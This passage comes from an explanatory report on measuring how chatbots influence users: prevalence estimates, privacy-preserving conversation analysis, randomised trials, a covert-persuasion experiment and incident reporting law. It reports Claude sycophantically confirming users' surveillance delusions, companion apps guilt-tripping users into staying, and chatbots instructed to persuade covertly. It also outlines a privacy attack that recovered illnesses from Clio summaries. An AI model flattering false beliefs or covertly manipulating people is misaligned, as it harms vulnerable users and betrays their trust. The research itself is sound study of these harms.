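| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
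|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. The 0.07% is close to Anthropic's 0.076% only by coincidence, since Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations and depends on what the chatbot did.

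None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused anything. Many people have a mental illness before they first use a chatbot, and some of the 560,000 may have benefited from talking to it. To learn about the chatbot's influence, the company also has to measure how it responds to such people. OpenAI did this, and estimated that an October update had reduced undesirable responses in live traffic by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance.

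Other measurements of the same update produced different results. On a set of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98%, so failures fell by about 95%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with an older one, GPT-4o, found only 42% fewer undesirable replies. These results don't contradict each other, because the comparisons use different conversations and different older models. But OpenAI uses the same written guides to train its models and to track their performance, so its automatic scores may be too high, and the clinicians' judgement is a useful check on them.

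When two of the clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians' agreement rate concerns the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not how accurately OpenAI can detect psychosis from a user's messages. OpenAI's post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detector.

OpenAI itself warns that the estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve, that future measurements may not be comparable with these, and that a system sensitive enough to be useful will produce false alarms. The 0.07% figure probably represents hundreds of thousands of people, but it isn't precise enough to serve as a baseline for judging whether next year's model is better.

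Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months to a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new total of 900 million weekly users and describes tests with long simulated conversations, but neither it nor OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) updates the percentages.

### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

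A classifier finds only the patterns that someone has defined. To discover new ones, a company needs some way to browse its conversations, and it would be a serious intrusion if employees simply read them. Anthropic's answer is a tool called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024). It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user is asking for, leaving out names and other identifying details.
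2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few users.
4. Another model writes a title and a short description of each remaining group.
5. A final model checks the descriptions for private information.

Staff see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations. In the disempowerment study, one description was of users who suspected that colleagues, relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. Claude had answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" and treated technical glitches as evidence. A search for manipulative tactics listed in advance could easily have missed this, because the users supplied the false beliefs and Claude only agreed.

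The descriptions are useful for discovering problems but not for counting them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they tend to be uncharitable, so agreement with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". If the model is asked what went wrong in a conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends that researchers measure how common something is with fixed-category classifiers, and use the descriptions only to understand what those categories contain.

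By that standard, the 0.076% is one of the disempowerment study's stronger findings, because it comes from a classifier with fixed categories. The study also found that most reality distortion involves sycophantic agreement and very little involves invented facts, but this finding deserves less confidence because it comes from a model's reading of 132 group descriptions.

Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find, because researchers who can't read the conversations can't easily see when a badly worded question has sorted them into the wrong groups. Anthropic had outside researchers test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results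 on real Claude conversations.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about affairs, debts and illnesses that they haven't mentioned to anyone else. They may reasonably object to a company searching those conversations for signs of weakness, even if a machine does the searching. The company could use a list of lonely or suggestible users to protect them, but also to sell them things.

Promises that nobody reads users' conversations apply only to particular tools. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when ChatGPT detects that a user is planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes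 a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material.

Even summaries can leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio they ran themselves, targeting invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover their illness in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when the attack produced an answer. The system's automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

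The attacker must plant conversations among those the tool will analyse. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, since an outsider doesn't know when a study will take place, most planted conversations would miss the random sample, and staff review the results before release. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from one set of published summaries, and they failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider an attacker who knows about a study in advance, such as an acquaintance of one of its researchers. They want formal guarantees, meaning mathematical limits on how much the published results can reveal about any one person.

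Whether a formal privacy guarantee is practical depends on what the company publishes. A company can protect counts with little loss of accuracy by adding a small random number to each one before publishing it. An error of one or two hardly matters when 700 users show signs of psychosis. Written descriptions are harder to protect this way, so a company has good reason to publish the counts and be much more careful with the descriptions.

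In *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, Skumanich and Kim (2026) propose a stricter approach that monitors only patterns across the whole system, with no user profiles and no tracking between sessions. This would protect privacy well, but it would miss much emotional reliance, which may not show in any single conversation.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT uses them only for serious risks of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests with risks spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. But the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes about people in crisis.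 Those mistakes may be acceptable if the notes help prevent a suicide, but it would be harder to justify keeping similar notes on everyone who seems too attached to their chatbot.

Companies usually store conversations even when they don't monitor them, so users lose some privacy either way. Without monitoring, nobody looks at the stored conversations until there is a lawsuit.

### After the conversation ends

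Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then come back to say "it wasn't me".

The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could find these cases only when users mentioned them in the same conversation. Most people with a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain. Others may have regretted what they did but never gone back to tell the chatbot.

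A transcript doesn't show what a user does after the conversation ends. The borrower with the broken boiler might end the chat with "thanks, I'll think about it" and that evening sign up for the expensive loan, ring a cheaper lender or borrow the money from a sister. Similarly, when someone who has talked to a companion app every night for months suddenly stops, they may have made new friends or be in hospital, and the company won't know which unless it has some way to ask.

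## Measuring what happens to users over time

A month after the conversation about the boiler, the company could ask the borrower which loan they took and whether they regret it. To measure how much the chatbot influenced them, the company would also need to know what similar borrowers did after using a different version of the chatbot, or no chatbot. This comparison is harder to get right than the follow-up.

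### Choosing what to measure

Before a trial begins, as before a baseline test, the company should write down which effects worry it, how it will measure each one and how large a change would matter.

| Possible effect | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Answers to the same question before the trial and weeks later | Agreement at the end of a chat |
| Spending | Total cost of the loan compared with the cheapest one available, and later regret | Clicks and completed sales |
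| Relationships | Time spent with friends, satisfaction with it, and whom people turn to for advice | Return visits |
| Wellbeing | Standard questionnaires on loneliness, depression and anxiety | Mood straight after a chat, thumbs-up ratings |

Companies already record how long people stay, whether they come back and how they rate replies. All three can improve while users become worse off. Long sessions can result from guilt trips, as with the pleading companion app. Short sessions aren't necessarily good either, since a loan chatbot that rushes people into signing would have shorter sessions than one that gives them time to think.

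The best evidence on ratings and return visits comes from a four-week trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Some people used a warm chatbot that sought a relationship with them, and others used a cold, formal one. After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A company that collected ratings only after first conversations would have greatly overestimated how much people would like the warm version a month later.

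Over the month, about 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. If those people kept coming back to a commercial app, they would look like satisfied customers in its retention figures. Ratings can also mislead, because people may like harmful replies. Anthropic found that users gave a high share of thumbs up to conversations its classifier had flagged.

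### Comparing users fairly

A holdout group gives the most reliable comparison. Suppose the company behind the pleading companion app randomly picks 5% of its users and gives them a plain goodnight instead for three months. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should start out similar in age, loneliness and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the holdout group then sleeps better than the other users by more than chance would explain, the pleading was harming users' sleep.

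This result would apply only to the pleading, these users and these three months. It wouldn't show whether the app as a whole is good for people, because both groups are still using it. To find that out, researchers have to recruit people who don't yet use the app and give it to a random half of them.

The company also has to count everyone in the group it assigned them to, even if they leave. If pleading drives away the users it upsets most, those who remain will look content. Users who switch products cause a different error. Suppose pleading shortens people's sleep by ten minutes a night, but 30% of the holdout group spend their evenings with a rival app that pleads just as much. The measured difference would be only seven minutes. A short survey question about other chatbots would reveal the problem.

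In a *staggered release*, everyone gets the change, but some users get it earlier than others. If the company chooses the order at random, the users still waiting serve as a temporary holdout group. If it releases the change country by country, it has to assume that the countries would otherwise have changed in the same way. Say the app adds voice calls in Britain in March and in Ireland in June. By the end of May, average loneliness has risen from 40 to 44 in Britain and from 41 to 43 in Ireland, so the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 points. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, British students had exams in May and Irish students didn't. A staggered release also can't detect harm that takes a year to develop if the last group gets the feature after three months.

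A *panel* surveys the same people repeatedly without assigning them to experimental conditions. It can run for years, cover several products and include people who have quit. It can show which changes tend to go together and which comes first, but not that one causes the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a panel in which Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Chatbot use and loneliness each predicted the other. Folk told 404 Media that this suggests a feedback loop, but cautioned that something else in people's lives could be increasing both. For instance, someone who has just moved to a new city may be lonelier and have more time for chatbots.

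Some effects may appear only with sustained use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. But the longer a study follows the same users, the more of them usually drop out. Researchers can correct for dropout statistically, though the correction depends on what they know about the people who left.

Dropout can hide a lot of harm. If 300 out of 1,000 users become lonelier, and 25% of them answer the final survey compared with 45% of everyone else, the survey would get 75 answers from lonelier users and 315 from the rest. Only 19% of respondents would have become lonelier, compared with 30% of all users.

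Users can also *donate data* by downloading their chat histories and giving them to researchers, as 38 people did for Jain and colleagues' study of memory. Donated chats can cover products from several companies, which no single company's records do, and they don't rely on people remembering what they said. But volunteers may be unusually comfortable with their chats, and they can delete embarrassing ones before donating. The histories also contain secrets about friends and partners who never agreed to take part. Donated chats alone show how a chatbot behaved but not how it affected users, so they are most useful when the donors also belong to a panel or a randomised trial.

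### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to argue for a policy whenever a conversation gave it an opening. To find out whether this would work, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a few weeks of ordinary use, such as planning trips and checking facts, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

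- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do so only where the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.
- **No persuasion (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction for eight weeks, but in the final survey another chatbot argued directly against the person's view.

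On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert campaign increased support for the side it argued by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation increased it by 21 points. On a more precise scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, so the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large.

The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or nearly 4 points. The three-question scale gives only slightly better evidence of a small effect, because its interval starts at almost exactly zero.

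The effect was small partly because many people never saw the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. Velez and colleagues then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested topics about money, which created more chances to bring it up. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention, and basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

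The argument also had little effect on the people who heard it. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction influenced people only through those arguments, the effect on people who heard one because of the instruction was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would provide more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those expected to provide the fewest, but their views didn't change by a larger amount.

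The experiment is good evidence against one theory of slow influence, that occasional nudges add up. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear upward trend. Any effect may have faded between mentions. In an earlier test on the same service, researchers paid people to discuss social media with a biased chatbot, and the participants moved 0.17 standard deviations towards its view. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 by the final survey, about nine weeks after the biased instructions ended.

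The researchers measured the 21-point effect of the open conversation immediately, and cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the 1-point covert effect was so small. The two figures therefore don't show how the effects compare over time, or how much of the 21 points would have lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the persuasion had worn off after five to ten months.

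The result also doesn't extend easily to companion apps. Most people rarely discuss basic income, but a lonely person may talk about their loneliness every night, which gives a companion app a chance to influence them in nearly every conversation, and the app can flatter them whatever the topic. A company that trained a model to persuade, or had it argue more forcefully, might also achieve more than this restrained instruction did. On the other hand, the participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and the chatbot argued about a policy on which few people have firm views. Both probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election.

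People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, possibly because of the payments, so a company that looked only at usage would not have noticed a problem.

### How many people a small effect takes

Suppose a company measures agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as in the baseline test, the number of people needed in each group is:

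n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference the company wants to detect. When d is 21 points, n is about 32. When d is 1 point, n is about 14,000, because detecting an effect 21 times smaller requires 21², or 441, times as many people. A yes-or-no question requires even more people. If opinion is evenly split, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and detecting a 1-point change requires about 39,000 people per group.

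People's answers vary mostly because some liked the policy before the trial began and others didn't. If the company asks everyone the same question beforehand, it can remove much of this variation by adjusting each person's final answer for their first one. The trial then needs 1 − r² times as many people as it would without the adjustment, where r is the correlation between the two answers.

| Correlation with the first answer | People per group for a 1-point effect | People per group for a 5-point effect |
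|---|---|---|
| No first measurement | 14,100 | 570 |
| 0.5 | 10,600 | 420 |
| 0.7 | 7,200 | 290 |
| 0.9 | 2,700 | 110 |

Velez and colleagues reduced their standard error from roughly 0.04 standard deviations to 0.018 by adjusting for people's earlier answers, including six about basic income. Without the adjustment, they would have needed about five times as many people to get the same precision.

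A trial needs more people if the change doesn't reach everyone. If it moves the people it reaches by 1 point but reaches only 60% of the group, the average effect is 0.6 points, and the trial needs 2.8 times as many people. A start-up with 20,000 users could detect an effect of about 1.2 points if it split them into two equal groups and everyone answered its surveys. If only a tenth answered, it could reliably detect only effects of about 3.8 points or more. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find the 14,000 people per group needed to detect a 1-point effect.

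Averages are a poor way to detect rare harms. If a chatbot makes one user in 1,000 worse off by 40 points and doesn't affect the others, the average changes by 0.04 points. Detecting that would take almost 9 million people per group. Counting severe declines takes far fewer. If one user in 1,000 would have had a severe decline anyway and the chatbot raises this to two, a trial with about 23,500 people per group could detect the increase. The company should therefore make the share of users with a severe decline a separate outcome.

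### What trials of companionship and advice found

Several randomised trials have followed people for weeks while they discussed personal matters with chatbots. They found changes in whom people turn to, but little lasting effect on average wellbeing. None of the trials described here measured spending, so they can't show what weeks of influence would cost someone like the borrower.

The best-known study is a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, and to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the newest analysis of the trial, examines whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. Among those assigned personal topics,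 the share who would choose AI rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. Both shares barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

The groups differed at the start, when only 20% of the people assigned non-personal topics would have chosen AI. Shi and colleagues still found a clear difference after adjusting for this. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it.

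The same trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), its heaviest users ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot. This part of the result has the same weakness as a panel study, because participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes a day and lonely people may have chatted more.

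Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomised the chatbot's behaviour instead. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to ask it for advice relative to friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real social contact lower (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with other people.

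The drop in satisfaction is small and comes from a measure the researchers had labelled exploratory. Three of their four main outcomes, including whether participants felt understood by other people, showed no significant difference. Dropout was 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the group without a chatbot, which had only two surveys to complete, so comparisons between chatbots are more reliable than comparisons with no chatbot. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so user choice alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

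Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial that varied warmth in finer steps. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a Llama model, from very cold to very warm, and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed emotional topics and half politics. The warm versions made people sadder about conversations ending and more interested in having an AI companion in future, each by about 6 points out of 100. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

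People became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than that moderately warm version, and models had been getting warmer each year.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimate was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this reflects a missed benefit more than direct harm. They compared both groups with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

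Smaller trials are less informative when they find no effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games, with no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With about 90 people per group, such a trial would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, which is roughly the effect the open political conversation had in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

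The choice of comparison also matters. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week study of 296 new students. The chatbot did no better at reducing loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal, but texting another student did reduce it. A company that compared its chatbot only with a journal would conclude that the chatbot was harmless, even though it might be replacing something better.

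One conversation can also affect what people do weeks later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed health, careers or relationships said they had followed its advice, but so did 60% of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. The 76% figure therefore overstates the effect of setting out to give advice. Wellbeing was no better in the advice group than in the control group.

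Evidence on the effects of chatbot memory is mixed. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked for advice every day for five days, and those with personalised models came to differ from the others in their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. Kirk and colleagues found that giving a chatbot memory for a month made little difference to most outcomes, though it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend.

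### Consent and withholding protections

It is hard to test a chatbot's influence with participants' full consent, because people who know exactly what it will try to make them believe may resist it. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive information, but the chatbot didn't reveal its instructions. This seems a fair compromise for adults who are discussing a policy and could easily change their minds again.

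Riskier trials need more protection for participants. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to stop a conversation and report harm, weekly debriefings, and a full explanation at the end. Luettgau and colleagues checked every reply for harmful advice before participants saw it. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would probably have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Luettgau and colleagues also limited the study to a single conversation, partly for ethical reasons. These precautions are right, but because of them researchers learn least about the people at greatest risk, such as someone in crisis who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

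Companies often run experiments on their users, usually with no consent beyond a clause in the terms of service. They can argue that this is no worse than an ordinary update, which changes the product for everyone without asking and without anyone learning from it. That argument works for tests that remove a suspected harm, but not for tests that add guilt trips to find out how much money they make. For example, if a companion app already pleads with every user who says goodnight, letting a random 5% leave without the plea makes nobody worse off. A company should test a suspected harm by removing it, and should get specific consent before exposing anyone to a new one. It should leave children out unless the question concerns them and their parents agree.

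Withholding a protection is harder to justify. Suppose a reminder to take a break would prevent one hospital admission per 10,000 users during a trial. Among 14,000 people who didn't get the reminder, one or two would probably be admitted who could have avoided it. But protections can fail or backfire. Instructions to put customers first, for example, made GPT-5.1 recommend sponsored flights more often. If a company skips the trial and gives every user a reminder that makes lonely people feel rejected, it may harm far more people and never find out.

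Doctors generally consider a trial of a new treatment ethical only while there is real doubt about which option is better. By that standard, a company may withhold an untested reminder from some users for a few weeks to test whether it works, but it may not withhold a crisis referral from someone who is suicidal. Nor may it withhold any protection that the law requires, such as China's reminder after two hours of continuous use. It can still compare two versions of a required protection. If it can't give a new one to everyone at once, it can choose at random who gets it first.

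The company should also decide in advance when to stop the trial, and have someone outside the product team check the results on fixed dates. Otherwise, if the team finds that the plain goodnight is better for users but worse for revenue, it has a reason to prolong the trial while the other 95% keep getting the pleading.

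## Collecting and investigating incidents

A trial with 14,000 people per group would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000. The company is more likely to hear about it from a worried relative, a doctor, a journalist or a lawyer. Their reports can't show how common the harm is, but they often describe what happened after the user closed the app, which the company's own data rarely shows.

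### What counts as an incident

Harm from a chatbot's influence, unlike a plane crash, may have no clear time, place or witnesses. For example, a nurse might start talking to a companion app for 20 minutes a night after her divorce. Five months later, she talks to it for four hours a night, no longer answers her sister's calls and has used up her sick leave. No single conversation caused this, and she won't complain because she thinks of the app as her best friend.

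A company's definition of an incident should include harm that builds up over many conversations as well as a single harmful reply. The OECD's definition of an AI incident already covers a series of events as well as a single one. The company should also accept reports from people other than the user, because users may not report the harm themselves. It should open a case on reasonable suspicion, since it can't know the cause before it investigates.

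The definition still needs limits, because it shouldn't cover someone who changes their mind about a tax after reading accurate arguments. A sensible rule is to open a case when the company receives a credible report of a manipulative method, or of serious harm that the chatbot may have contributed to. If an update makes a million people sleep ten minutes less a night, the company should open one case about the update rather than one for each user.

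### Which incidents companies must report

Legal definitions are narrower. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report *serious incidents* to national authorities. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
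- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The provider must report once it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement across several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

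The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents partly as an early warning system for authorities. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules have been postponed, so Article 73 will have little practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, whether or not they signed the Code of Practice. The Code sets specific deadlines for signatories and expressly includes mental health. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while a case is open and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

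In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents. These laws concern dangers such as stolen model weights, loss of control and mass casualties. The table shows how each duty applies to a dependency like the nurse's and to a chatbot that shifts its users' political views.

| Duty | Deadline | Months-long dependency | Shift in political views |
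|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or widespread infringement | Only if the system is high-risk and the dependency seriously harms health | Only if the system is high-risk and breaches fundamental-rights law |
| EU, Code of Practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | Yes, if the model contributed to serious harm to mental health | Only if there is a breach of fundamental-rights law |
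| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | Yearly, from July 2027 | Only as part of a count of crisis referrals | No |

The nurse's case would probably go unreported. Her companion app isn't a high-risk system. If she became severely depressed, the company that made the underlying model might have to report it under the Code, but her sister's email went to the start-up that runs the app.

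Political influence fits the definitions even less well. If a general assistant secretly moved 10 million voters by 1 percentage point, about 100,000 of them would change sides without anyone being injured or losing money. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but doesn't list it as a serious incident. Regulators could fix this by adding large-scale covert manipulation to the list, without requiring proof of harm to any individual.

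The deadlines also favour providers that don't investigate. The 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, and a provider that never investigates the sister's email may never learn that its product contributed to the harm. Even incidents that are easier to recognise can be hard to classify. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be.

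### Where reports come from

User complaints cost the least to collect, but people rarely complain about a chatbot that flatters them. A good complaint form is open to relatives as well as users, has a field for when the problem began, and lets users attach the conversation so that staff can identify the product version.

Clinicians may know about a patient's illness, sleep and family, which a transcript may not show. But they need to ask about chatbots, and they must protect the patient's confidentiality when they pass on what they learn. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that the US drug regulator combines doctors' observations with data on whole populations. They also suggest an ombudsman that citizens could report AI harm to.

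Courts can force a company to hand over internal records, though usually years after the harm. Journalists are faster, but they tend to choose dramatic cases. Public incident databases draw mainly on news articles, so they probably miss harms that journalists don't cover.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz studied whether companies notice their own failures. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then searched the reports for keywords and other signs that companies had met their duties under the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and the NIST framework.

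Of the 480 incidents, 77.1% showed no evidence of post-market monitoring. Outsiders, such as journalists, users and researchers, discovered 456 of them, and companies discovered the other 24. Of the incidents companies discovered, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of those outsiders discovered.

That gap is much weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it looks. The researchers used how an incident was discovered as one of their signs of monitoring, so incidents that companies found themselves were bound to score better. Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that companies that monitor may be better run in general, and that many incidents companies find and fix never become public.

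The 77.1% isn't a rate of lawbreaking either. The analysis applied the monitoring duty to all 480 incidents, although the duty covers only high-risk systems and its main requirements haven't started to apply. A company may also monitor its product without any journalist mentioning it. The researchers excluded scams, malicious misuse and pure misinformation, so the sample provides little evidence about deliberate manipulation. The safest conclusion is that the public can rarely tell from incident reports whether a company was monitoring.

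### From the first report to a judgement on cause

#### Triage

Staff should first check whether anyone is in immediate danger and, if so, get help before investigating, as China's rules require in some emergencies. They should then rank cases by how serious the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and whether other users are still exposed to it. For example, one credible report of a hospital admission should come before 200 complaints about an annoying tone.

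The email from the nurse's sister describes a serious decline, though not an emergency. Whoever reads it should open a case that day and record the date, because a legal deadline may be counted from it.

#### Preserving the logs

The company should then stop any automatic deletion of the relevant records. To explain why the app replied as it did, investigators need the conversations, model version, system prompt, stored memories, settings, any text from connected tools, and a record of which experiments the user was in. An app that changes every fortnight would have had about ten versions during the nurse's five months, so the log should link each message to a version.

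Engineers will want to fix the problem immediately, but doing so can destroy evidence of its cause. Article 73 of the EU AI Act forbids a provider from altering a system during an investigation in ways that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. A company that saves a working copy of the old version can fix the live product and still study what went wrong.

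The nurse hasn't agreed to any of this, and her sister can't agree for her. A fair compromise is to preserve the conversations without reading them and then ask the nurse for permission. Staff should read them without her consent only if someone is in danger or the law requires it.

#### Reconstructing what happened

If she agrees, investigators can put her daily use, the product's updates and events in her life on one timeline. It might show that she stopped seeing friends in February, that the company released a clingier version on 3 March, and that her nightly use rose from 40 to 150 minutes over the next two weeks. The update couldn't have started her withdrawal from friends, but it may have made it worse.

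Next, they can replay her messages many times to both the February and March versions, since chatbots choose their words partly at random and one replay proves little. If the March version pleads with her in 70 of 200 replays and the February version in 6 of 200, the update almost certainly made pleading more likely. The replays can't show whether the pleas kept her awake.

#### Judging the cause

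Drug-safety reviewers grade how likely a drug is to have caused the harm, using terms such as "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". The grade depends on the timing, the other explanations and whether the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug. The nurse's case would be "possible" at first, because her divorce could explain much of her decline. It might become "probable" if she began sleeping and seeing friends again after the company removed the pleas, and nothing else in her life had changed.

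Group evidence helps, but it can't settle an individual case. Suppose a trial finds that severe declines rise from one user in 1,000 to two when a chatbot pleads. If the pleading never prevents a decline, it accounts for half of the declines among users who receive it. Investigators still wouldn't know whether it caused the nurse's decline.

### The Character.AI cases

This kind of evidence has reached the courts in lawsuits over Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued in Florida, naming the company behind the app, its founders and Google as defendants. She alleged that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide.

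In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed without deciding whether they were true, according to a summary of court records (Moen 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, a ruling that would have strengthened the company's free-speech defence. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

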